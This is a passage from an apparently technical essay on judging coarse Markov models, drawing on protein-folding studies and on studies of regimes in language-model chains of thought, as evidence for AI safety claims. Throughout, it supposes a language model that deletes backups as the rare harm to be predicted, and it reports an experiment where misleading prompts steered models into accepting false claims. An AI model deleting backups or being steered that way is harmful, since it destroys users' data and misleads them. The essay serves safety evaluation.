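Kozdoba and Mannor also prove that slightly more than twice as many coordinates as the system's intrinsic dimension are enough to preserve everything predictable. The proof doesn't give a method for finding them, and direct training fell short on the disguised measurements until they started it from the general-purpose compression. They tested the method only on simulated data, and, like VAMP, it relies on an assumption that excludes deterministic systems.

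### A harm that ranks sixty-fifth

The same arithmetic applies to a rare harmful state. Suppose a language model's behaviour can be described by seven independent bits. Six change slowly, each with an eigenvalue of 0.98 per step, and might record properties such as the conversation's language, topic and tone. The seventh is on when the model is doing something harmful. It switches on with probability 0.01 per step and off with probability 0.5, so its eigenvalue is $1-0.01-0.5=0.49$.

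Six bits have $2^6=64$ independent functions, counting the constant and all the products. The product of all six has the smallest eigenvalue, $0.98^6$, or about 0.89, so all 64 outrank the harm bit. A model that keeps the 64 best functions is optimal by VAMP-2 but contains no information about whether the system is doing harm. Yet if the system starts without harm, the harm bit has a 63% chance of coming on at least once in 100 steps.

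The first 64 functions give a VAMP-2 score of 56.76. Adding the harm bit as the sixty-fifth raises the score to 57.00, a gain of 0.4% that could easily be smaller than the sampling noise. A researcher going by the score would therefore have little reason to add it.

Kozdoba and Mannor's score does better here if the coarse model is allowed enough coordinates. With seven, one for each bit, the score is 70.39. Leaving out the harm bit lowers it to 56.76, a 19% drop that is hard to overlook. But with only six coordinates, one bit has to be left out. Leaving out one of the slow bits lowers the score further, to 35.91, so the six-coordinate model with the highest score leaves out the harm bit.

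All of these scores measure how predictable something is, not how important it is. If each step had a 1% chance of being harmful regardless of what came before, the harm bit's eigenvalue would be zero, and dropping the bit would not worsen any of the scores. It is therefore safest to make the harmful behaviour a coarse state by hand and use the score only to divide up the rest.

### The dispute over slow processes

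Chemists have argued over a milder version of this problem for years. In the roundtable by Zuckerman and colleagues, Vincent Voelz's contribution, "VAMP is not a panacea", says that the slowest motions are often not the ones of interest. He writes that his group keeps running into this problem with Folding@home data. When a huge number of simulations start from a folded protein, the protein may unfold in just one of them. VAMP then treats the difference between that run and the others as an important slow process, and someone has to clean the data by hand.

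This happens because a function that equals 1 in a region only an unusual run visits, and 0 elsewhere, hardly ever changes within a run, so its autocorrelation is close to 1. Removing such runs may be right for a chemist studying typical folding behaviour, but it could be a serious mistake for a safety claim, because the one run in a thousand that behaves differently may be the run in which the language model deletes the backups.

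Voelz also says that scores have made model building "more rigorous, but arguably more challenging". Modellers now have to decide how many combinations of features and settings to try, and the more they try, the more they depend on careful cross-validation. A neural network can also produce the best-scoring states without offering any physical insight, which he thinks is partly why simpler linear methods remain popular. According to the roundtable's concluding remarks, too, the most interpretable model need not have the best score.

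One argument for variational scores is that earlier practice was worse. Scherer, Husic and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Selection of Features for Molecular Kinetics*, recall that before 2013 modellers chose states and features by trial and error and relied mainly on looking at plots. A score lets modellers compare options on data not used to build the model, and lets others repeat the comparison. Scherer and colleagues used the cross-validated VAMP-2 score to rank ways of describing twelve small proteins. A combination of internal angles and distances between parts of the chain scored highest for six of them, and the surface area exposed to water scored lowest for all twelve. The ranking was much the same whether they scored five processes or ten.

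The assumption that slow processes are the important ones held for most of their proteins, but not all. In nine of the twelve proteins, folding was the slowest process, and in a tenth it was the second slowest. In the other two, none of the five slowest processes had much to do with folding, even though the simulations contained at least ten foldings and ten unfoldings of each protein.

For the WW domain, a small protein, plain atomic coordinates scored highest. But when Scherer and colleagues built full models, the second and third processes they found using the coordinates were artefacts of overfitting within the folded shape. The lower-scoring combination of angles and distances revealed a real rearrangement, in which two strands slide past each other. They advised against using the coordinates despite the higher score. Cross-validation hadn't prevented the error, possibly because they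 had split the trajectories into short blocks, so pieces of the same run could appear in both the training and test sets.

Both camps accept that the score finds slow processes and that someone has to check whether these are the relevant ones. I side with the defenders on the narrower question of whether to use a score at all, because discarding bad candidates quickly is very useful. But the defenders concede the larger point. Scherer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that no systematic method existed for modelling the dynamics of a chosen quantity instead of the slowest dynamics.

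In the roundtable, Edina Rosta and Ahmed Fadhluddin show how much the two aims can differ. They took a model of a particle moving among nine wells and calculated how best to alter the energies of its states to speed up a simulation. When they targeted the slowest process, the whole system relaxed 1,308 times faster, but the particle took longer than before to get from one chosen well to another. When they directly targeted the mean first-passage time, which is the average time to first reach the target well, that journey became 947 times faster.

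## What validated models of molecules have got right and wrong

Chemists test how far coarse models of real molecules can be trusted by using the few simulations long enough to show the slow events many times. They can compare a coarse model that has passed the usual tests with what the simulated molecule did.

### Two models with a known answer

HP35 is a 35-unit piece of the protein villin that folds unusually fast. In one simulated trajectory of 300 microseconds, it folds 33 times and unfolds 32 times. Nagel, Sartore and Stock (2023), in *Towards a Benchmark for Markov State Models*, used this trajectory to examine a model with twelve coarse states, defined by the distances between parts of the chain that touch in the folded protein. The implied timescales level off at a lag of about 10 nanoseconds. This is early enough to be useful, because the slowest process, which *Markov-Type State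 Models to Describe Non-Markovian Dynamics* identifies with folding as a whole, has a timescale of about 1.5 microseconds.

The model also gets the course of folding right. The chain collapses within about 150 nanoseconds, takes about 1.7 microseconds to escape from the unfolded region, and then settles into its final shape within about 100 nanoseconds. The model's main folding routes agree well with those in the trajectory. It reproduces the wide spread of folding times, although its median time is somewhat too short.

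A larger error comes from the simulation itself. The simulated protein takes 1.8 microseconds to fold and the real one takes 0.7, so even a perfect coarse model of this trajectory would overestimate the real folding time by a factor of about two and a half.

He, Paul and Roux (2021), in *A critical perspective on Markov state model treatments of protein–protein association*, studied barnase and barstar, two proteins that bind to each other. To get enough data, they simplified each amino acid to a single bead and let four pairs of beads attract. They ran 25 microseconds of simulation in total, in which the proteins bound and separated many times, and built several models at a lag of 12 nanoseconds. One model used six features of the pair, and another used only the distance between them. The table gives each model's difference from the direct simulation, with its reported error in brackets.

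| Quantity | Six features | One distance |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding constant** | −0.3% (±1.9%) | −1.6% (±2.3%) |
| **Rate of binding** | −13% (±1.5%) | −6% (±1.1%) |
| **Rate of separation** | −9% (±1.0%) | −4% (±1.3%) |

The binding constant depends only on how much time the proteins spend together, and both models get it right. The rates come from mean first-passage times, and they are all too low, by several times the reported error. Part of the gap may arise because the direct figures define binding as being within a fixed distance, while the models define it by a division into two clusters. He and colleagues regard the results as good agreement, and an error of 10% is small for most chemical purposes, but it might be enough to invalidate a safety claim with a narrow margin.

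In each study, the model and the reference it was compared with came from the same simulation. The comparison therefore measures how much the grouping and the Markov assumption distorted the data, but not how well the model would predict a new simulation.

### Relaxation times and passage times

Suárez, Wiewiora and colleagues (2021) made the comparison more generally in *What Markov State Models Can and Cannot Do*, using well-validated models of protein folding. The models accurately reproduced correlation functions that decay more slowly than the lag time. These are relaxation quantities, which describe how the state of a whole population of molecules stops depending on where it started. The models were reliable for path quantities, which depend on what individual trajectories do along the way, only if the states lasted longer than the lag time. Path quantities include mean first-passage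 times and the routes between two states. Suárez and colleagues call this a much stricter requirement, and point out that most practical tests of these models rely on relaxation quantities.

The eight-site chain shows where path quantities go wrong. Suppose a particle starts at site 2 and the quantity of interest is the average number of steps until it first reaches {7,8}. The paired model with a lag of one step predicts 36 steps, but the true answer is 60. Splitting the journey into stages, with any setbacks included, locates the error:

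| Stage | Paired model (steps) | True average (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| **From {1,2} until first reaching {3,4}** | 6 | 6 |
| **From there until first reaching {5,6}** | 12 | 21 |
| **From there until first reaching {7,8}** | 18 | 33 |
| **Whole journey** | 36 | 60 |

The model moves particles on too soon because it ignores which side of a pair they entered from.

A longer lag improves the relaxation time steadily but does something different to the passage time. These values assume unlimited data:

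| Lag (steps) | Slowest implied timescale | Predicted time to reach {7,8} |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 9.7 | 36 |
| **5** | 16.7 | 69 |
| **20** | 18.5 | 115 |
| **True value** | 19.2 | 60 |

At a lag of 20 steps, the implied timescale is within 4% of the true value, but the predicted passage time of 115 steps is nearly double the true one. The model no longer makes the mistake about the point of entry. Its prediction is about right for an observer who looks at the particle only once every 20 steps and misses the visits in between.

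At some lag between one and five steps, the predicted passage time equals 60, but only because two errors cancel. Plotting the predicted passage time against the lag would show this, since the curve keeps rising instead of levelling out. Suárez and colleagues suggested this check, and Arbon, Zhu and Mey (2024) used it on selected models of their own in *Markov State Models: To Optimize or Not to Optimize*. For a claim about how soon or how often something happens, this plot is more informative than the usual plot of implied timescales.

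Edina Rosta and Ahmed Fadhluddin's particle with nine wells shows the same split. The change that best sped up the slowest process filled in the wells and lowered the barriers almost symmetrically, so it favoured no particular direction. Under that change, the chosen journey to a target well ran at 0.76 times its former speed. The change that sped up that journey made the starting side less stable and left the target well unchanged. A researcher therefore can't assume that a language model's slowest process will show how soon the model will reach a particular harmful state.

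### How to get passage times right

One remedy is to count the visits that a long lag skips. In the roundtable by Zuckerman and colleagues, Aaron Dinner and Jonathan Weare say that early attempts to calculate passage times from Markov state models gave very uncertain results, largely because modellers built the transition matrix before bringing in the start and target states. Their own method stops each trajectory when it first enters either state, so a visit in the middle of a lag counts as an arrival. With a lag of 20 steps, this lowers the eight-site chain's predicted passage time from 115 steps to about 60, provided that the last interval is counted only up to the arrival. With a lag of one step, no visits are skipped, so the prediction stays at 36 steps.

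Aristoff and colleagues also remove the other error by using two transition matrices. The first is the ordinary one, estimated at equilibrium. For the second, the modeller keeps only the stretches in which the trajectory has visited the starting state A more recently than the target B. Each stretch ends when the trajectory reaches B, and the next begins in A one lag time later. For the eight-site chain, the second matrix is the one with entries such as 4/21 and 3/21, which describes a particle that restarts at site 2 after reaching {7,8}.

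The passage time then follows from how often the restarted particle is in B. Let $m$ be the average time from A to B and $\tau$ the lag time. A full cycle consists of one journey and one restart, so it takes $m+\tau$ on average, and the observer sees the particle in B exactly once per cycle. The share of observations in B is therefore

$$\pi_B=\frac{\tau}{m+\tau}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m=\frac{\tau}{\pi_B}-\tau$$

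In the second matrix that share is 1/61, which gives $61-1=60$ steps. If the modeller only adds the restart to the ordinary matrix, the share is 1/37, which gives 36 steps.

This argument requires a steady state and data in which each group's detailed states appear in their steady-state proportions. Under those conditions the formula is exact for any grouping and any lag, even if the labels don't have the Markov property. A longer lag still delays the first observed arrival.

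Some quantities need both matrices, including the committor, which is the probability of reaching one chosen state before another. From {3,4}, the true probability of reaching {7,8} before {1,2} is 30%. The two matrices together give exactly that, while the ordinary matrix alone gives 33%. This error is much smaller than the one for the passage time, so a model's accuracy on one path quantity is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. The committor formula also assumes detailed balance and the passage-time formula doesn't, so the passage-time formula is more promising for a language model that starts afresh with a new prompt after every run.

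The method's main difficulty is that, to build the second matrix, the modeller has to trace each piece of trajectory back to its last visit to A or B, and short pieces may not reach back that far. Aristoff and colleagues recommend an algorithm called RiteWeight, which regroups the data at random many times and adjusts the weight of each piece until the weights agree with the steady state. Reweighting can't supply transitions that nobody observed. The two matrices are useful when the data consist of shorter pieces. If a researcher already has many complete runs from the first prompt to the deletion, averaging their lengths gives the passage time without any matrix.

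### Missing data

The results so far for the eight-site chain assumed unlimited data. He et al. found that a model based on the distance between the proteins was quite inaccurate with 5 microseconds of simulation instead of 25. Its binding constant and rates were vastly different from those of their long-simulation model.

In *Uncertainties in Markov State Models of Small Proteins*, Kozlowski and Grubmüller (2023) measured how much such errors matter compared with the modeller's choices. They ran 288 one-microsecond simulations of each of four proteins and built 104,789 models from different portions of the data. Because they had no independent right answer to compare against, they measured how much the slowest timescale varied between models. On average, switching to a different set of simulations changed it about five times as much as any other source of variation they examined, such as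 the lag time or the number of states.

Modellers usually report an error bar from a Bayesian calculation based on the number of observed transitions. This error was one of the smallest contributions to the uncertainty, no larger than the effect of changing the random seed in the clustering program. The calculation takes the list of states as given, so it leaves out any shape the simulations never reached.

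Agreement between small data sets was not reassuring either. For three of the four proteins, the spread between data sets first grew as Kozlowski and Grubmüller added simulations, because different sets came to include different shapes. It shrank only after most sets included most of the shapes. For one protein, the estimated slowest timescale jumped by five orders of magnitude once the data reached 8 microseconds. They recommend building models from increasing amounts of data and watching how the results change, instead of relying on a single model's error bar.

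That jump happened because the software kept only states that the simulations had both entered and left again, linked by transitions in both directions, and discarded the others as dead ends. With more data, the simulations returned from many of the discarded states, which then joined the model at once. Discarding dead ends makes sense for a molecule at equilibrium, which must eventually come back from every shape. But a language model that deletes the backups can't undo the deletion, so the same software might, without warning, drop the state that the safety claim is about.

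### Better scores for a different process

Arbon and colleagues tested whether a computer could make the modelling choices. They estimated more than 280,000 models from long simulations of two small proteins, chignolin and BBA. They started with 140 randomly chosen combinations of features and settings, then used an optimisation algorithm to search for combinations with a longer slowest timescale or a higher variational score. A longer timescale should mean a better model, because grouping normally makes slow processes look too fast.

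For chignolin the gain was at most 5.5%, because most of the random choices already gave similar answers. For BBA, the algorithm increased the slowest timescale by 128%. But the slowest process in the winning model was a change between two misfolded shapes rather than folding, so the longer timescale did not mean that the model described folding more accurately. The gain was also small compared with the uncertainty. In the best of the random models, the estimated slowest timescale was 20.4 microseconds, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 176.

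They advise looking at the molecular shapes behind each process before comparing numbers. Husic, McGibbon and colleagues had also warned, in *Optimized parameter selection reveals trends in Markov state models for protein folding* (2016), a study of twelve folding proteins, that precise predictions of rates depend on the chosen features. A search over ways to label chains of thought could go wrong as it did for BBA. It might improve its score by choosing labels that distinguish, say, English from French instead of planning from checking.

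### What the specialists trust

The contributors to the November 2026 roundtable know these results, and several produced some of them, but they draw different conclusions about how to check a model.

Gregory Bowman uses implied timescales only as a first filter and says that "the real test" is quantitative comparison with experiment. He prefers measurements that a model can predict with few extra assumptions, such as how often a hidden pocket in a protein is open. He uses thousands of small states because all the shapes in a state should then give nearly the same signal in the laboratory.

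Giuseppe Giangreco and Amedeo Caflisch worry about the data a model is built from. Simulations of large molecules almost never run long enough to visit every region in the right proportions, and the starting structures leave a bias. They write that a model estimated entirely from such data is "merely a depiction of the data" in coarse form, with no information about whether the sampling was sufficient. A Chapman–Kolmogorov test can't provide that information, because both sides of the comparison come from the same data. Giangreco and Caflisch suggest leaving out poorly sampled regions and adding at least one analysis that needs no grouping. On a simplified protein with a very long reference trajectory, leaving those regions out brought passage times significantly closer to the reference. I would be reluctant to leave them out when making a safety claim, since a poorly sampled region may be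 where the harm is.

Michael O'Connor and Xuhui Huang keep both standard tests but expect future models to include memory explicitly instead of waiting for it to fade. They also test the model's picture of a transition by starting new, short simulations from structures that the model places at the dividing point between two states, and checking whether these go to either side about equally often. They warn that when a neural network's slowest timescale is ten or more times that of a conventional model, the network has frequently overfitted.

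Daniel Zuckerman would abandon the Markov assumption altogether and use the two matrices. Much of the case against single-matrix passage times comes from *Markov state models revisited* and the 2021 comparison, both of which he co-authored. Frank Noé, who developed much of the standard theory, also co-authored the 2021 comparison.

Vincent Voelz writes that these models estimate the rates and pathways of rare events very well, and that the difficulty lies in the equilibrium populations. This seems at first to contradict the pattern in the comparisons, because the reverse was true for barnase and barstar. The difference is probably due to the amount of data, since He and colleagues saw many bindings and separations, whereas Voelz is describing proteins that almost never unfold during the simulations.

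Much of the disagreement is about which error is largest. Zuckerman's method corrects an error that would remain even with unlimited data, while Giangreco and Caflisch see the data as the problem. The results of Kozlowski and Grubmüller favour the second view for proteins. For the everyday behaviour of a language model, the errors of a single matrix could be the main concern, because a company can generate millions of runs. For very rare behaviour, missing data would again be the largest problem.

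### What could play the part of experiment for a neural network

Chemists compare the coarse model with the simulation, and the simulation with the real molecule. For HP35, the second comparison revealed the larger error, because the simulated forces are only approximate.

Running a neural network is the real process, so there is no gap between simulation and reality. The corresponding gap is between test conditions and actual use. A researcher might build a coarse model from runs on tidy practice tasks, while the company's employees give the system vague instructions, unfamiliar tools and files full of errors. The closest thing to an experiment would therefore be new runs under realistic conditions and records of actual use.

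Bowman's preference for measurements that need few assumptions also applies well to neural networks. A program that labels sentences may assign the wrong ones to the coarse state "deletion", but anyone can check whether the backup files still exist. Before the new runs begin, the researcher could use the coarse model to predict what share of them will end with missing files and how many steps will pass before the first deletion. A failed prediction would count against the model even if it had scored well on the old data.

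This check works only for events that happen often enough to be counted. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that a harm occurs in fewer than one run in ten million, a researcher would need about 30 million runs with no cases. The coarse model would be most useful for claims about such rare events, which are also the hardest to compare with experiment.

O'Connor and Huang's short simulations suggest a partial solution. A researcher can save the text of a run just before a risky step, restart the language model from that point a thousand times, and count how often it then deletes something. The saved texts must be ones the system reaches by itself, in realistic proportions. Otherwise the count has the same fault as the paired model, which was accurate for the average particle in {3,4} but wrong for those that had just arrived.

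## Tests of this kind on neural networks so far

Researchers have tried few of the chemists' checks on neural networks, even though most of the checks need only labelled runs and new runs of a language model are easy to generate. Only one study appears to have applied a Chapman–Kolmogorov test to states found inside language models. Other studies fit a coarse model and measure how well it predicts one step ahead. A separate line of work replaces parts of a network with simpler ones and runs the modified network from start to finish.

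### Regimes in chains of thought

Harrasse and colleagues studied how further training for reasoning changes the inside of a language model. They compared four base models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with counterparts trained for reasoning. They used problems from three mathematics benchmarks and from MMLU-Pro, which covers broader knowledge.

A small encoder network first turns each sentence's activation vector into a few coordinates, and is trained to give neighbouring sentences similar coordinates. The switching model has a few hidden regimes, each with its own linear rule for predicting the next sentence's coordinates, and a transition matrix that gives the probabilities of moving between regimes.

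Harrasse and colleagues report how far the matrix's second-largest eigenvalue is from 1, which is enough to calculate an implied timescale at a lag of one sentence. The timescales below are approximate because they come from averages over benchmarks and repeated runs.

| Model | Steps that stay in the same regime, base | The same, reasoning | Timescale in sentences, base | The same, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
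| **Llama, 8B** | 70% | 82% | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| **Qwen, 1.5B** | 78% | 79% | 3.6 | 13.8 |
| **Qwen, 14B** | 78% | 77% | 5.4 | 7.8 |
| **Qwen, 32B** | 74% | 79% | 6.6 | 8.6 |

In every pair, the reasoning version retains information about its past regime for longer. But Harrasse and colleagues give no timescales for longer lags, so we don't know whether the timescales level off or keep rising, as those of the eight-site chain did.

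### How strong is the evidence that the regimes lack memory?

Harrasse and colleagues checked the Markov assumption in two ways. One was a Chapman–Kolmogorov test over two sentences. With $T$ for the one-sentence matrix and $\hat T^{(2)}$ for the matrix counted directly over two sentences, they calculated

$$r=\frac{\lVert T^2-\hat T^{(2)}\rVert}{\lVert\hat T^{(2)}\rVert}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They compared this residual with the one they got after shuffling the regime labels. Most reasoning models had residuals well below the shuffled ones, while the base models were more scattered. The results appear only as points on a plot, and neither the text nor the appendices give numerical values.

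A shuffled sequence is an odd baseline for this purpose because it has no memory. If both matrices come from the shuffled labels, the exact residual is zero, so any measured residual is sampling noise. A sequence with memory can still have a lower measured residual than the shuffled one, because labels that mostly stay the same produce less noise.

The eight-site chain, grouped in pairs, shows how this can happen. Its exact residual is 0.093, which comes entirely from memory. A rough calculation for a sequence of 200 transitions gives a residual of about 0.12 for the chain and about 0.20 for its shuffled copies, so the chain would pass the test. With 10,000 transitions, the shuffled residual would fall to about 0.03 and the chain would clearly fail.

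The strength of the plot as evidence therefore depends on how small the shuffled residuals were. Some of the benchmarks have thousands of problems, so the noise may have been low. If it was, the result would be good evidence of consistency over two sentences. But if the shuffling changed only the two-step counts and not $T$, a low residual would show only that the order of the regimes matters.

Two sentences is also a short interval compared with the regimes' timescales of 8 to 14 sentences. In the eight-site chain, prediction error roughly doubled between two steps and ten steps.

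The other check compared a first-order model, which predicts the next regime from the present one, with a second-order model, which also uses the previous one. It scored both models with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which combines goodness of fit with a penalty for each extra parameter. The first-order model had the better BIC in the large majority of runs with reasoning models. Unlike the two-step test, this check uses longer histories directly.

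The criterion can still miss a modest amount of memory. With five regimes, a first-order model has 20 free probabilities and a second-order model has 100. If the data contain 10,000 transitions, the criterion prefers the second-order model only if the extra label improves predictions by more than about 0.05 bits per sentence. The result shows that a longer memory doesn't improve predictions enough on average to justify the added parameters, but memory could still be strong in one rarely visited regime.

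Another difficulty is that the labels came from an algorithm that assumes a first-order chain. When a sentence could belong to either of two regimes, the algorithm decides partly from the fitted transition matrix, so the labels lean towards sequences that such a chain makes likely. The algorithm also uses later sentences, but a coarse-graining has to assign a state from the detailed state at that moment.

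In another experiment, where later sentences weren't available yet, Harrasse and colleagues assigned each activation vector to the regime with the nearest centre. Repeating both checks with labels assigned that way would remove most of this circularity.

### What the controls rule out

Their controls are more convincing on whether the method itself created the regimes. The encoder could have created them, because it learns to place neighbouring sentences close together. So they retrained it on random pairs of non-adjacent sentences from the same chain of thought. The reasoning version still stayed in its regimes more than the base version in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark that they tested. They also removed a statistical assumption meant to encourage persistence, which changed almost nothing.

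They then shuffled the sentences before fitting the switching model. For the 14B reasoning model on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, the average stretch in one regime fell from 8.0 sentences to 3.0. The switching model also became worse than a single linear rule at predicting the next sentence's coordinates. The regimes therefore depend on the order of the sentences and aren't just clusters of similar activations.

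The same difference between base and reasoning models appeared on the problems that both versions had solved, so the greater persistence isn't simply a sign of more correct answers.

In a state-swap test, Harrasse and colleagues kept each regime's linear rule but applied the rules to the wrong regimes, and the predictions became much worse. This result is less informative than it looks, because the algorithm fits each rule to the sentences it has assigned to that regime, so many arbitrary groupings would also show some loss. The shuffled-sentence control is better evidence. With the sentences in their true order, the switching model had a modest but consistent advantage over a single linear rule on two of the mathematics benchmarks, explaining between 4 and 12 percentage points more of the variation.

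None of these controls tests whether earlier regimes help predict the next one. They are evidence of structure over time, but they do not show whether that structure is closed.

### Do the regimes correspond to stages of reasoning?

To interpret the regimes, Harrasse and colleagues had another language model assign each sentence to a stage such as planning, calculating or checking. In the 1.5B reasoning model, one regime contained 78% of the material that expressed uncertainty and 68% of the self-checking. Planning was less concentrated in any one regime.

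Gupta and Kumar reached the opposite conclusion in *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete*, using one of the same reasoning models, an 8B Llama. They fitted a switching linear model to 997 solutions to mathematics problems. The overlap between the fitted states and the phases of reasoning was at most 0.005, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The states instead followed position in the text and token type.

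The studies used different layers and different methods of reducing the activations to a few coordinates. Gupta and Kumar found that the directions in which activations vary most are unrelated to the directions that distinguish the phases, so the standard reduction method discards the phases. Harrasse and colleagues used an encoder that may preserve the phases. When they tried the standard method, it tended to produce many short-lived regimes.

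If this explanation is right, both results can be correct, but the named stages depend on the choice of encoder. Prinz and colleagues could trust their peptide's timescales more because several clustering methods gave the same answer. Regimes in chains of thought don't yet have this support from multiple methods.

### Steering and pruning with the regimes

Harrasse and colleagues also used the regimes to change a model's behavior. In their transplantation experiment, they applied the regimes and transition matrix of a reasoning model to its base version. Every 20 tokens, a program identified the base model's current regime, looked up the most likely next regime in the reasoning model's matrix, and nudged the activations towards it.

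With the nudges, the models solved between 22% and 60% of the problems that the base model had failed in all eight of its attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. A problem counted as solved if the model got it right at least once in eight new attempts.

Comparing the result with zero overstates the effect. The problems were chosen because the model had failed them eight times, so it would solve some of them in eight fresh attempts with no intervention. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail eight times in a row with probability 66%, and will then succeed at least once in the next eight attempts with probability 34%. The experiment needed a second round without nudges, and ideally one with nudges of the same size in random directions. Without these controls, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the transition matrix.

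The pruning experiment compared a new method, PrefixGuard, with a proper baseline, self-consistency, which samples several answers and picks the most common one. PrefixGuard begins four solutions, stops each at a quarter of its allowed length and continues only the one with the best score. The score penalises time spent in regimes that previously led to wrong answers, and also depends on the likelihood of the transitions and other factors.

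PrefixGuard was more accurate than self-consistency in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and 2.1 percentage points less accurate in the other. Its average gain over all 12 was 4.5 points. The largest gain was 12.5 points, from 87.5% to 100%, on a set of only 21 problems where the baseline's results had a standard deviation of 21.7 points.

The regimes therefore seem to contain some information about whether a solution will succeed. The score combines several ingredients, so this result is weaker evidence that the transition matrix is accurate. The method can also work without an accurate matrix, because a label can be a useful warning sign even if the next label depends on labels much earlier in the sequence.

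### Forecasts over fifty sentences

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, fitted a similar switching model to about 40,000 transitions between sentences from eight language models. They reduced the data to 40 coordinates that contain about half of the activations' variation, and found four regimes. The switching model explained about 68% of the variation in the next sentence's activations on new data, compared with 51% for a single linear rule.

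The main data set is unsuited to testing long predictions because its transitions came from roughly 9,800 chains of thought, with only about four per chain on average. Carson and Reisizadeh also removed transitions in which the activations barely changed. This makes the remaining transitions easier to study but discards evidence about how long the activations stay in one place.

A second experiment comes closer to a test over many steps. Researchers inserted misleading prompts into the reasoning of two language models, on topics such as vaccination and conspiracy theories, and recorded about 3,000 runs of roughly 50 sentences each. After each sentence, they asked the model whether the false claim was true. In most runs, the model's answers stayed near full rejection of the claim or moved sharply to full acceptance.

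A three-regime switching model predicted whether a run would end in acceptance, with 88% accuracy for one language model and 85% for the other. Runs simulated from the switching model had a similar spread of final beliefs to the real runs, and a statistical test found no significant difference. Acceptance is an undesirable outcome, and a safety claim needs predictions of this sort.

Several details weaken these results as evidence. Carson and Reisizadeh don't specify how much of a run the model was given before it predicted the ending, and predicting sentence 50 from sentence 45 is much easier than from sentence 1. The paper's text and table also give conflicting results for the simpler methods. The sample could have been too small to show a significant difference between real and simulated runs.

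The experiment also shows that a transition matrix can depend on the prompts. Misleading prompts greatly increased the probability of entering the regime in which the model accepts the false claim, so a matrix fitted to ordinary prompts would underestimate how often the model enters that regime under attack.

The coarse model also transferred poorly between language models. When fitted to a 70-billion-parameter Llama on GSM8K, it explained 73% of the variation in new runs of the same kind and 65% on a different task. The same fitted model explained 48% and 37% on Mistral-7B, a smaller model from another family. A safety claim about a new language model should therefore use a coarse model fitted to and tested on that language model.

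### Memory in other sequences of labels

Other studies describe chains of thought as movement between a few labelled states. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues) clusters reasoning steps and fits a first-order Markov chain to the clusters. *Modeling Hierarchical Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Shahariar, Shayegani and colleagues) approximates reasoning as a finite-state machine with six states. *PRISM* (2026) uses four categories, including calculation and verification. It lets the researcher choose how many earlier categories the transition probabilities depend on, which makes it easy to check whether a longer history improves predictions.

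Two studies of language-model output report such a check. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) labels each token by whether it is part of a hallucination, a stretch of invented content. It compares models that predict each label from the previous one to four labels. Each extra label improved the fit by a statistically significant amount, but raised the log-likelihood by less than 0.35%. The paper therefore uses a first-order chain, in which a hallucination lasts about 11 tokens on average.

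That is a sensible way to report the result, but the percentage is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have the same label as the one before. Earlier labels could matter much more at the few points where a hallucination begins, and a safety claim would be about those points.

*Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) groups tokens by how unlikely each one is under a language model. Once the current group is known, the previous group adds 0.0076 bits of information about the next one in text written by GPT-5-chat, and 0.0045 bits in human text. The paper calls this negligible, which is probably right for detecting machine-written text. But the effect can still matter for predictions about a whole document. Over 1,000 tokens, 0.0076 bits per token add up to 7.6 bits, enough on average to favour a model that uses both groups over one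 that uses only the current group by nearly 200 to 1.

It is also possible to begin with a process whose closed description is known. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) studies language models that read sequences generated by small hidden Markov models. Someone who knows the generator can summarise everything useful in the past as a belief state, meaning the list of probabilities $b$ of being in each hidden state. After token $x$, the new belief state is

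$$b'=\frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{\sum_j\bigl[b\,T^{(x)}\bigr]_j}$$

where entry $(i,j)$ of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of producing $x$ and moving from hidden state $i$ to $j$. The old belief state and the new token are enough to calculate the next belief state, so this description is closed.

In all but one of the chosen generators, the belief state contains more information than the probabilities of the next token, so two histories can lead to the same prediction for the next token but different predictions further ahead. These generators can therefore be used to test whether a network keeps information that one-step accuracy doesn't require. The paper reports that language models form the geometry of belief states from their input text. These small generators could also serve as a benchmark for methods that label activations, much as HP35 does for models of protein folding.

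### One linear rule for every layer

Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, studied how a language model's activations change from layer to layer. They recorded one activation vector at every layer for each prompt. For each of 57 school and university subjects, they used 100 prompts to fit a single matrix that takes the vector at any layer to the vector at the next.

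In a 36-layer model, the prediction for the next layer was off by 18% of the vector's length on average. Much of this accuracy is due to neighbouring layers having similar activations. On five of the subjects, predicting no change gave an error of 24.5%, compared with 19% for the fitted matrix.

The average also hides large differences with depth:

| Step | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| **Token embedding to layer 1** | −4% |
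| **Layer 1 to 2** | 35% |
| **Layer 2 to 3** | 48% |
| **Layers 3 to 33** | about 99% per step |
| **Layer 35 to 36** | 73% |

To study single steps, Kayal and Dashti start every prediction from the true vector at the previous layer, "so errors do not compound". They report no test in which the matrix is applied to its own predictions. A coarse model has to pass such a test to stand in for the network.

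Their figures allow a rough estimate of what would happen. Let $A$ be the fitted matrix and $r_\ell$ its error at layer $\ell$, so that $x_{\ell+1}=Ax_\ell+r_\ell$. After $k$ layers, the total error is

$$x_{\ell+k}-A^kx_\ell=\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}A^{\,k-1-j}\,r_{\ell+j}$$

In the middle layers, 99% of variation explained corresponds to an error of about 10% per step. Each layer's error then passes through all the later applications of the matrix, which may stretch or shrink it. If they do neither, and the activation vectors keep roughly the same length, the total error after 30 steps is about 55% when the errors point in unrelated directions and 300% when they all point the same way. Predicting all zeros would give an error of 100%.

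The result could be better if later steps shrink the errors. But a prediction that starts from the token embedding goes wrong at the first step, where the matrix explains none of the variation. A separate matrix for each layer might solve that problem, and Kayal and Dashti suggest fitting one to each block of layers.

### Replacement models

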